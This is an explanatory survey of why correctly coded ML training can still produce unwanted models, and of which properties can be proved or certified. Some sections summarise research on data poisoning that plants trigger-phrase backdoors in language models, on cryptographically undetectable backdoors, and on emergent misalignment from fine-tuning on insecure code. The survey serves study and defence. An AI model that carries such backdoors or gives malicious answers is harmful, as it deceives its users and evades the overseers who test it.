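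## How do correct pipelines produce models that behave in unwanted ways?

In the toy network, a correct script left one weight at the initial value set by the random seed. Experiments on networks of practical size show similar effects, and some trace unwanted behavior to accurate data or to a few bad examples. None of the teams proved its code correct, but each kept the training code fixed and varied something else, such as the seed or the data, so a bug in the code cannot by itself explain the different results.

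### The same script with different seeds

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples similar to the training data.

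The team then tested the models on examples where a common shortcut fails: answering "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best model was far from mastering the grammar. The models differed mainly in how heavily they relied on the shortcut.

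D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They retrained image classifiers, changing only the random seed, then tested them on ordinary images, artificially corrupted images and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. BiT is a larger network that was pretrained on a much bigger image collection.

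| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 runs differed more than ten times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A run's score on ordinary images was also a poor guide to its score on corrupted images, so choosing the run with the best test score would not have helped much. The seed mattered far less for brightness and ObjectNet.

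Language models showed a similar pattern. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models performed about equally well on this task. But the correlation between a model's gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Their evidence on medical images is more mixed. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training. Ten models for skin conditions varied more than chance would predict on only one of four skin types (p = 0.03). With four tests, the chance of at least one such result is about 11% even when there is no effect.

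A follow-up to McCoy's experiment, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), found that the models using grammar and the models using the shortcut sit in separate basins, or low regions of the loss. The seed can change ordinary accuracy too, as Pham's team found for image classifiers. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) estimated the standard deviation between seeds at 0.21 points for a smaller BERT model and 2.08 for a larger one, based on 1,000 fine-tunings of each.

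### Patterns that really do predict the label

Some unwanted behavior appears whichever random seed is used in training. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so any accurate model would probably have used them.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain adversarial examples in a similar way. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a model misclassifies it. Suppose every cat photo has a tint of +0.01 and every dog photo a tint of −0.01, too faint for people to see. A classifier that uses the tint classifies every training and test image correctly, but reducing a cat photo's tint by 0.02 can make the classifier label it a dog.

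Let y be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let f(x) be a feature, meaning any number computed from the image. The feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to each image:

average of min over δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0

For the tint, the first average is 0.01. If the attacker can shift the tint by 0.02, the second average is 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, so the tint is useful but not robust.

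To test whether real images contain such features, the team altered each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabeled it with that class. The new labels look wrong to people. The team trained new networks on only these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labeled images.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
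|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a class fixed by the true one (for example, every dog becomes a cat) | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR10 would give 10% accuracy. The new networks must have learned faint patterns that the alterations added and that also occur in ordinary images.

Researchers have challenged parts of this account. Gabriel Goh found that when the new class is random, a little of the accuracy can come from visible features that the alteration strengthens. This does not explain the last row, where the visible features consistently point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network could not learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that predictive patterns are one cause of adversarial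 examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. People can also probably perceive the patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which, for most of the altered images, people guessed well above chance which label a computer would give.

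Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so it treats the tint like any other accurate clue. Engineers who want the model to ignore the tint have to change the objective, for instance to the average, over the training examples, of the largest loss an attacker can cause by making permitted changes to each one. A proof that code minimizes the ordinary average loss gives no assurance about the new objective.

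### A small number of poisoned documents

Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to training data. Attackers may do this to create a backdoor, which is unwanted behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents it takes to make a language model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but behave normally otherwise. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, training the larger ones on proportionally more text.

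The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make large models harder to poison. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

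The training code worked correctly in all these runs, and a test without the trigger would have shown nothing unusual. But gibberish is a simple behavior, and a more complicated one might require more documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, so they have not demonstrated an attack on a finished product.

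### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect came from the examples, since *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it did not appear with secure code, or with insecure code that the data presented as educational.

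In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI team (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced emergent misalignment and also caused it with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its answers, also caused it when the scores rewarded bad advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 17% to 35% across several models and subjects, while fine-tuning on good answers rarely produced misalignment.

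Wang and colleagues attribute the misalignment of fine-tuned models to a pattern that the original model already contained. They split the model's internal activations into many features and found one that is most active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this view by extracting a persona pattern before any fine-tuning and intervening on it, with random patterns as controls.

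Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. They measured how far 822 user prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, closer prompts produced more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. The −0.73 is somewhat inflated, because the team averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as medical advice as code, cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

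When Li and colleagues instead instructed a model to act as an evil character, a prompt's distance from the training data made no difference. This is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch the model to a new character, but it is compatible with a weaker account in which fine-tuning activates the persona feature more strongly on prompts that resemble the training data.

The effect may also be easier to disturb than early reports suggested. Wang and colleagues removed it with about 200 harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a faster recovery in a Qwen model, after about 40 examples. But that recovery largely disappeared once they made the good and bad answers equally long. They tested only one model, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's result has the same cause.

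### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that don't mention it. Cloud and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues describe it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as the wolf, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, then train a "student" copy of the original model, without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes names the wolf far more often than it did before training.

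According to Nief and colleagues, the effect depends on a setting in the training script. Their students used LoRA, a method that leaves a weight table W₀ unchanged and trains two narrow tables A and B, so that the new table is

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

Here r is the rank (the width of the narrow tables), and α scales the change. With r = 8, the digit reader's 784-by-120 table would need 7,232 trained numbers instead of 94,080.

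In a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the wolf appeared in 8.9% of answers before training. Afterwards it appeared in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The team found no effect when they trained all the weights directly or when they used Llama 3.1. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Without the system prompt used in training, the rank-32 student's figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. The random seed used to generate the numbers mattered much more than the training seed.

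Calling the effect an artifact of LoRA may be an overstatement. Cloud and colleagues found it most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can also pass through a judge model's scores, although it established this in only 17 of 48 experimental settings.

Ordinary text can also pass a trait from a teacher model to a student. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) trained students on a teacher's faithful paraphrases. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. Removing text that mentions the trait is therefore not enough to prevent this. The teacher and student were the same model, and evidence for transfer between different models is mixed.

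The proposed explanation is that the trait changes a few of the tokens the teacher picks, even in a list of numbers. Nief and colleagues cite an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues in which leaving these tokens out of the training loss removed the effect.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A malicious trainer has more options than someone who can only add documents to the training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves two theorems about such a trainer. Both concern efficient tests, whose running time grows at most polynomially with the length of a secret key.

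The first theorem applies to any model and assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures. The trainer keeps a secret key and adds a check that changes the model's output only if the input carries a valid signature made with that key. A tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to notice any difference from the clean model. The theorem doesn't cover testers who can inspect the network.

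A trainer can plant a backdoor in some models while using the prescribed algorithm and data, by tampering only with the random numbers. This has been proved for certain methods that learn over random features, which compute a large set of random functions of the input and train only the weights that combine them. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even with access to the weights, the architecture and the training data. The result hasn't been shown for networks that train all their weights, which include today's language models.

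A proof that the code works for every dataset and seed would still hold in the second case, because the code is correct. The specification would also have to include the source of the random numbers. If the seed came from a public source that the trainer doesn't control, the trainer could no longer choose the random numbers.

Poisoned labels can't hide a backdoor this well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who influences training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Let S be those examples, let Train(S) be the resulting model, and let B be 1 if the backdoor fires on an input and 0 otherwise. Then

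h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a program that has learned from examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's own training will fail as well. In experiments on four language models, a rule with an easily learned key worked for both attacker and defender, and a rule with a hard key worked for neither.

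The defender still needs examples of triggers, which a developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have. But the comparison shows that code verification can help, because a proof that the trainer ran the agreed code on honestly generated random numbers would rule out the tampering in the second theorem and leave the data as the main place to hide a backdoor.

### Is a fault in the data a bug in the pipeline?

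How strong a conclusion these experiments support depends on whether the pipeline includes the training data. If it does, 250 poisoned documents are a defect in the pipeline; otherwise, the pipeline correctly processed a bad input. D'Amour and colleagues use "pipeline" both ways. They describe pipelines as built around a training dataset but also write that a pipeline takes in training data.

It is more useful to call data faulty when they break a requirement that someone could have checked before training than to call them faulty whenever the model behaves badly. The second rule would make all bad behavior a sign of faulty data by definition, and it would be no help before training.

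| Case | What varied | Could a check of the data have found a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts and corrupted images | Seed | No, every run used the same data |
| Adversarial examples | Small changes to test images | No, the labels were right and the patterns real |
| Poisoned documents | A few hundred documents | Yes, if the check found them |
| Insecure code | Answers in the training data | Yes, a security review could flag them |
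| Subliminal learning | The model that wrote the data | Not from the content alone |
| Tampered random features | Random numbers | No, the data were as prescribed |

A rule against vulnerable code would reject the insecure code dataset, but it would also reject the educational version, which did not cause emergent misalignment. Li and colleagues used a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for badly tuned recorder music, that causes emergent misalignment although its answers are neither false nor dangerous. A check for subliminal learning would need a record of which model wrote each example and of that model's traits.

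If the data count as part of the pipeline, the pipelines that used poisoned documents weren't correct, and those that used insecure code probably weren't either. The experiments with seeds and adversarial examples still show that correct code and accurate data don't guarantee the intended behavior. These cases are also the hardest to repair. A developer can delete a poisoned document, but retraining with a new seed only produces another model that the training data don't fully determine. D'Amour and colleagues recommend writing down the required behavior and testing each trained model for it.

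## What can be proved about a trained model without examining its weights?

Some guarantees about a trained model hold whatever its weights are. Others follow from how the training algorithm uses its data, from statistics, or from a record of the training run. All of them are much weaker than a guarantee that the model behaves as intended, and most hold only if the code is correct.

### Properties for all weights

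The simplest example is softmax, which turns the scores z₁, …, zₙ into the probabilities exp(zᵢ)/S, where S is the sum of all the exponentials. These add up to S/S = 1 for any scores, and therefore for any network weights. The proof doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate, and it assumes exact arithmetic. On a real computer, the exponentials of large scores overflow unless the code first subtracts the largest score from all of them, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

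Causal masking gives a more useful property. A language model that learns to predict each token from the ones before it must not use later ones. According to *zkLLMPoT*, Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-Coder are all variants of one such design. These models pass information between positions in an operation called attention. For positions i and j, attention computes a score sᵢⱼ from the tokens there, and a value vⱼ from the token at j. The output at position i is a weighted average of the values, in proportions given by the softmax of position i's scores. The mask sets sᵢⱼ to minus infinity whenever j comes after i, and since exp(−∞) = 0, that value drops out of the average. With three tokens, the outputs are

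output 1 = v₁

output 2 = (exp(s₂₁)·v₁ + exp(s₂₂)·v₂) / (exp(s₂₁) + exp(s₂₂))

output 3 = (exp(s₃₁)·v₁ + exp(s₃₂)·v₂ + exp(s₃₃)·v₃) / (exp(s₃₁) + exp(s₃₂) + exp(s₃₃))

The third token doesn't appear in the first two formulas. If all the unmasked scores are 0 and the values are 1, 2 and 4, the outputs are 1, 1.5 and 2.33. Replacing the third token with one whose value is 10 changes only the last output, to 4.33. The other operations in these models treat each position separately. So if positions 1 and 2 don't depend on the third token before any given layer, they still don't after it, whatever the weights.

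The proof fails if the code builds the mask wrongly. A mask that starts one place too late lets position 2 use token 3, which is the token it has to predict. The training loss would then fall very low, and so would the test loss, because the same code computes both. Rounding also leaves a small gap in the proof, because lengthening the text can change the last digits of earlier outputs.

Symmetry under permutation means that the order of the inputs doesn't affect the output. A network has this property if it applies the same function to each input, adds up the results and passes on only the sum, since a sum is the same in any order. This suits a set of measurements but not a sentence, because the network would give "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor" the same output.

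A monotone network never lowers its output when an input rises. A lender might want a credit score that never falls as income rises. A network is monotone if all its weights other than biases are nonnegative and its activation functions are increasing, like relu, because sums and compositions of increasing functions are increasing. In the toy device from earlier, h(x) = a·relu(x) + b·relu(−x) must not be positive for readings between −3 and −1, and whether a correctly trained model met this requirement depended on the random seed. If the programmer writes b as −exp(β) and trains β instead, b can't be positive, so h(x) is never positive for negative x and the device meets its requirement for every seed and dataset.

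The restriction prevents the network from learning some functions. Suppose the labels are 1 at both x = −1 and x = 1. The unrestricted network fits them exactly with a = b = 1, but the restricted one can't output more than 0 at x = −1, so its mean squared error is at least 0.5.

Engineers can also limit how much a network's output changes when its input changes. Multiplying by a weight table stretches the distance between two inputs by at most some factor, and relu never increases a distance. If the code divides each table by its factor, the network's outputs are never further apart than its inputs, whatever the weights. If a digit reader built this way gives its top answer a score 0.5 above the next, an attacker has to change the image by a distance of at least 0.5/√2, about 0.35, to change the answer. The bound doesn't show that the original answer was right.

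This restriction can rule out functions that the bound allows, such as |x|, which never changes faster than x does. In a network with one layer of relus, no bias terms and a stretch factor of 1 in each layer, the absolute slopes to the left and right of 0 add up to at most 1, however wide the layer is. The closest such a network can get to |x| is |x|/2, and its error on the two examples above is 0.25. The restriction should affect classifiers less, because dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change which is highest. Even so, image classifiers with strict bounds have generally been less accurate than ordinary ones.

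### Differential privacy

A model can reveal whether a particular person's data were in its training set. Differential privacy limits this, and it is a property of the training algorithm, not of any one set of weights. Call two datasets D and D′ adjacent if they differ in one example. A randomized algorithm Train is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all adjacent D and D′ and every set S of possible weights,

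Pr[Train(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Train(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε limits how much one example can raise the probability of any outcome. The maximum factor is e^ε, which is 1.23 for ε = 0.21, about 20 for ε = 3, and nearly 3,000 for ε = 8. The algorithm may break that limit with probability δ. de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, point out that an algorithm may release the entire dataset with probability δ and still satisfy the definition, so δ has to be tiny.

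The guarantee extends to the trained model. Anything computed from the weights alone, such as an answer to a question or the result of an attack not yet invented, corresponds to some set S of weights that produce it, so the same inequality applies.

Private training usually changes each step of gradient descent. The program computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch and shortens any longer than a limit C to length C, which is called clipping. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays the same. The program then sums the gradients and adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C, and the noise hides a change of that size.

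Privacy losses add up over the steps. Rényi differential privacy, a variant that makes the sum easier to track, has an adjustable parameter α > 1. A step on the whole dataset costs αC²/(2σ²), and a total cost of ρ converts to

ε = ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

For 100 steps with C = 1, σ = 50, δ = 10⁻⁵ and α = 25, ρ is 0.5 and ε is about 0.98. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (Sato, 2026) gives machine-checked proofs of these rules. Training on random batches needs a harder argument, and the draft proves only a rough bound for that case.

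Clipping and noise make models less accurate. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary and private fine-tuning of two language models, each with about a billion weights, on two tasks. The first is sorting news articles by topic. The second, MNLI, is deciding how two sentences are related, and guessing would score about 33%.

| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.2, news | Llama 3.2, sentences | VaultGemma, news | VaultGemma, sentences |
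|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 79.5% | 90.7% | 59.9% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 77.1% | 48.3% | 83.9% | 37.7% |
| Private, ε = 3 | 75.3% | 46.2% | 82.5% | 36.3% |

Most of the loss comes from training privately at all. Tightening ε from 8 to 3 adds only one or two points to the loss, although it cuts e^ε by a factor of about 150. VaultGemma was already private before this fine-tuning. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes the model as the largest open-weight language model trained from the start with a formal privacy guarantee. Tests found no memorized training text in it, but its developers acknowledge that it is less useful than models trained without privacy.

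The guarantee also weakens quickly as more documents differ. If 250 documents differ instead of one, ε is 250 times larger, so ordinary settings give no useful protection against 250 poisoned documents.

### When the code doesn't match the privacy proof

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested the published code for Backpropagation Clipping, a new private training method. The method reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST digits with a claimed privacy guarantee of ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, about 30 times stronger than that of earlier methods.

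They trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus one mislabeled image. They then guessed that a model had seen the extra image if its loss on that image was below 2.64. The guess was "yes" for 4,922 of the models that had seen it and for 174 of those that had not. Differential privacy requires that

(true positive rate − δ) / (false positive rate) < e^ε

The measured ratio is about 28, but the claim allows a ratio of at most 1.23. After allowing generously for chance, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ε is above 2.79. They estimate that 1,000 models, which take about eight hours on one graphics card, would have been enough to refute the claim.

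The cause was that the code divided by the batch size twice. The loss was an average over the batch, so each example's gradient had already been divided by the batch size, here 4,096, before it was clipped. The code divided by the batch size again when it calculated how much noise to add, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. With the correct noise the model was much less accurate, so its good test score was partly due to the bug. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier private training programs with very similar mistakes.

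*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for such bugs without training thousands of models. The tool runs a program on two adjacent datasets with the same random numbers, and on the second run it forces every noise-adding function to return its output from the first. Any other difference between the runs means that private data have leaked into code that should not depend on them. The tool also compares the inputs to the noise-adding functions. If a program counts three records in one dataset and four in the other and doubles the counts, the inputs are 6 and 8. If the programmer declared that one record changes the input by at most 1, the program adds too little noise.

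An audit of 12 libraries found 13 violations. In one, the code cleaned the data and then computed its result from the uncleaned version. In another, the noise could shrink to exactly zero. Opacus, a library for private training in PyTorch, scaled its updates by a number derived from the size of the dataset, which changes when someone adds an example. This matters mainly for small datasets. The audit stopped at the first bug in each program, so there may be more. A clean result doesn't prove that a program has no violations, because the tool checks only the datasets and paths it tries.

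Noise generators can also be faulty. A program that adds rounded noise to 0 can produce a slightly different set of numbers than one that adds it to 1, so a single output may reveal the true value. De Medeiros and colleagues built SampCert, which avoids this by using exact arithmetic to draw noise from discrete versions of the bell curve and the related Laplace distribution. More than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean show, among other things, that SampCert's programs draw from the right distributions, and Amazon Web Services uses the programs in its privacy products. But SampCert would not have prevented the bug in Backpropagation Clipping, because even a correct generator returns noise of the wrong size when it is given the wrong σ.

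Auditors who can only submit datasets and inspect the resulting models can't establish privacy if the trainer is dishonest. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a trick from research on undetectable backdoors, in which a valid signature in the dataset switches the trainer's program to an algorithm that leaks the data.

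### Average error on similar data

Differential privacy also limits overfitting. If one example can barely change the model, the model can't do much better on that example than on a new one. With ε = 0.21 and a training accuracy of 98%, the expected accuracy on new examples from the same source is at least 0.98/1.23, or about 79%.

Generalization bounds make this kind of claim for ordinary training. Suppose a weights file can hold N different models, and someone draws n training examples independently from one source. Then, except with probability p, every one of the N models satisfies

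error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((ln N + ln(1/p)) / (2n))

The bound holds for all N models at once, so it applies to whichever one training produces, even if the training code has a bug. For the digit reader's 7,850 weights in 32-bit format, 60,000 images and p = 0.01, the added term is 1.20, which makes the bound useless because an error rate never exceeds 1. With two bits per weight, the term falls to 0.30.

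Held-out images give a much better bound. They are not used to choose the weights, so N is 1. With 10,000 of them, the added term is about 0.015. This requires running the model but not examining its weights.

The 2019 system MLCert contains proofs of such bounds that the proof assistant Coq has checked. This rules out mistakes in the derivation, but the bounds still depend on the assumption that future images come from the same source as the training data. They also limit only the average error rate, so a digit reader with an error rate below 2% could misread every 7 that has a crossbar if such digits make up 1% of images.

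### Proofs of training

A proof of training shows how a model's weights were produced. The trainer first publishes commitments, short codes that fix the data and weights without revealing them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that the proof then shows that the trainer ran each update's forward pass, backward pass and weight change on the committed data and weights. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the training algorithm stays public, which is a drawback for companies that treat it as a trade secret.

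Such proofs take a long time to generate. *zkLLMPoT* cites a system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes for each update of the image classifier VGG11, so 1,000 updates would take more than ten days. Fine-tuning with LoRA is faster to prove because only the small added matrices change. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per update, or roughly five to nine hours for 1,000 updates, and anyone can check the final proof in under 0.2 seconds. But the proof covers an approximation of ordinary fine-tuning, because the method replaces floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones and looks up functions such as softmax in tables. This raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%.

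*zkLLMPoT* proves only the model's loss on a set of texts, which avoids the computation needed to prove the training run. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the trainer can't tune the model to those texts. *zkLLMPoT* reports times for the main operations, not for the complete proof. A trainer can also prove the result of a check on particular weights without revealing them, which *Certified but Private* (2026) does for small networks.

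Proofs of private training need to show only that the trainer clipped the gradients and added the noise. Bell and colleagues cut the time to produce such a proof for a simple classifier of MNIST digits from about 100 hours to 3 on a laptop. Their training algorithm finds points close to the minima of a series of loss functions, and checking such a point takes much less work than finding it. The method requires a loss with a single valley, which rules out neural networks. Proofs of private training also assume that the prescribed algorithm is private. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a method that needs less computation, in which a protected part of the processor monitors private training on ordinary graphics cards.

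| System | What it certifies | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Every update | VGG11 | About 15 minutes per update |
| Akgül and colleagues | Every update of LoRA fine-tuning | Language models | 16.8–31.2 seconds per update |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Loss on an auditor's texts | 1.1–1.5 billion weights | 41–59 seconds for the main operations |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Loss on an auditor's texts | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations |
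| Bell and colleagues | Differential privacy | Logistic regression on MNIST | 3 hours |
| Training Witnesses | The updates and data, by sampling | 2.02 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |

The method in the last row checks random updates instead of proving every one. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) adds a program to the training run that writes a signed record of each update, with fingerprints of the data, the optimizer's state and the weights. To fingerprint a weight table, the program multiplies it by a fixed narrow table and hashes the result. The program then replays a random 1% of updates and compares the results with the record. The method needs no stored checkpoints, and Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights.

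If only a replay can expose a false update, a trainer who falsifies k of them goes undetected with probability 0.99^k. That is under 1% for 500 false updates but about 90% for ten. In the experiments, the certificate exposed nearly all data tampering on the scale known to poison a model, but the tampering was spread evenly over the run. A trainer who packed it into a few updates would have a better chance of going undetected, although the poison might then work less well. Replaying more updates would reduce that chance but slow training.

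The fast version also relies on an assumption that the cryptographic proofs don't need. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't alter the code of the program that signs the record or forge its behavior, even though the program runs on the trainer's own machine and only obfuscation protects it.

Neither kind of certificate covers what the weights compute, so a training run whose declared data includes 250 poisoned documents still gets a valid certificate.

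## How is a trained model itself verified, and does the result depend on correct code?

A verifier treats a network's weights as constants and tries to prove that a property P holds of the output f_θ(x) for every input x in a region X. It can report that the property holds, return a counterexample (an input in X whose output breaks P), or stop without an answer. A sound verifier is also complete if it proves every property that holds, given enough time.

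The most common property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. For the simplest digit reader, which has a single table of weights W, a formula settles it. If c is the right digit, j is another digit and each pixel may change by at most ε, the gap between their scores shrinks by at most

ε · (|W[1, c] − W[1, j]| + … + |W[784, c] − W[784, j]|)

If the gap is 3, the sum in brackets is 50 and ε is 0.02, the gap stays at 2 or more. George and colleagues applied a check of this kind to 360 images of digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. Their classifier labeled 349 correctly, and the check proved for 318 of those that no permitted change alters the answer.

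### Bounding and splitting

Networks with relus need more work. For the toy network with a = b = 1 and x between −1 and 1, plain interval analysis gives [0, 2], which is too loose to prove that h(x) ≤ 1.5. Splitting the region at x = 0 solves this, because on each side one of the two relus is 0 and interval analysis gives [0, 1].

Each further split can double the number of pieces, so good tools first look for tighter bounds. Instead of enclosing a relu's output in an interval, they enclose it between two straight lines. When x lies between −1 and 1,

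relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding the lines cancels x and gives h(x) ≤ 1 without any split.

For the lower line, any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid, because relu(z) is never below α·z, but the choice of α can greatly affect the resulting bound. For example, the function relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 0.5) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. For x from 0 to 1, its upper bound is x − 2α(x − 0.5). The maximum of this bound is 1 if α is 0 or 1, but 0.5, the function's true maximum, if α = 1/2.

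The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent. If the bounds are still too loose, it picks a relu whose input could have either sign, splits the problem into two cases, one for each sign, and bounds each again. It drops the cases that the bounds settle and keeps splitting the others. PyRAT splits the input region for small networks and relus for large ones.

### The 2026 competition

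Such tools compete every year in VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,618 questions, each consisting of a network, a property to check and a time limit. The largest network is an image classifier with 138 million weights, and the smallest have a few hundred or fewer. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one.

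α,β-CROWN won. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The table shows its results on five benchmarks.

| Networks | Weights in each | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
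| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Classifiers of digits and small photographs | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Classifiers of CIFAR100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

When researchers first posed the verification questions about the ACAS Xu networks, the answers took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools each answered all 186 questions, with a limit of about two minutes per question.

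The proposers chose the networks and properties behind the 94%, so it is not a success rate for arbitrary ones. They made the CIFAR100 benchmark harder by discarding images that a basic method could verify, and the vision transformer benchmark easier by shrinking the networks to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights. These small transformers classify only about 60% of small photographs correctly, and the property allows each pixel to change by at most 1/255, a single step of brightness.

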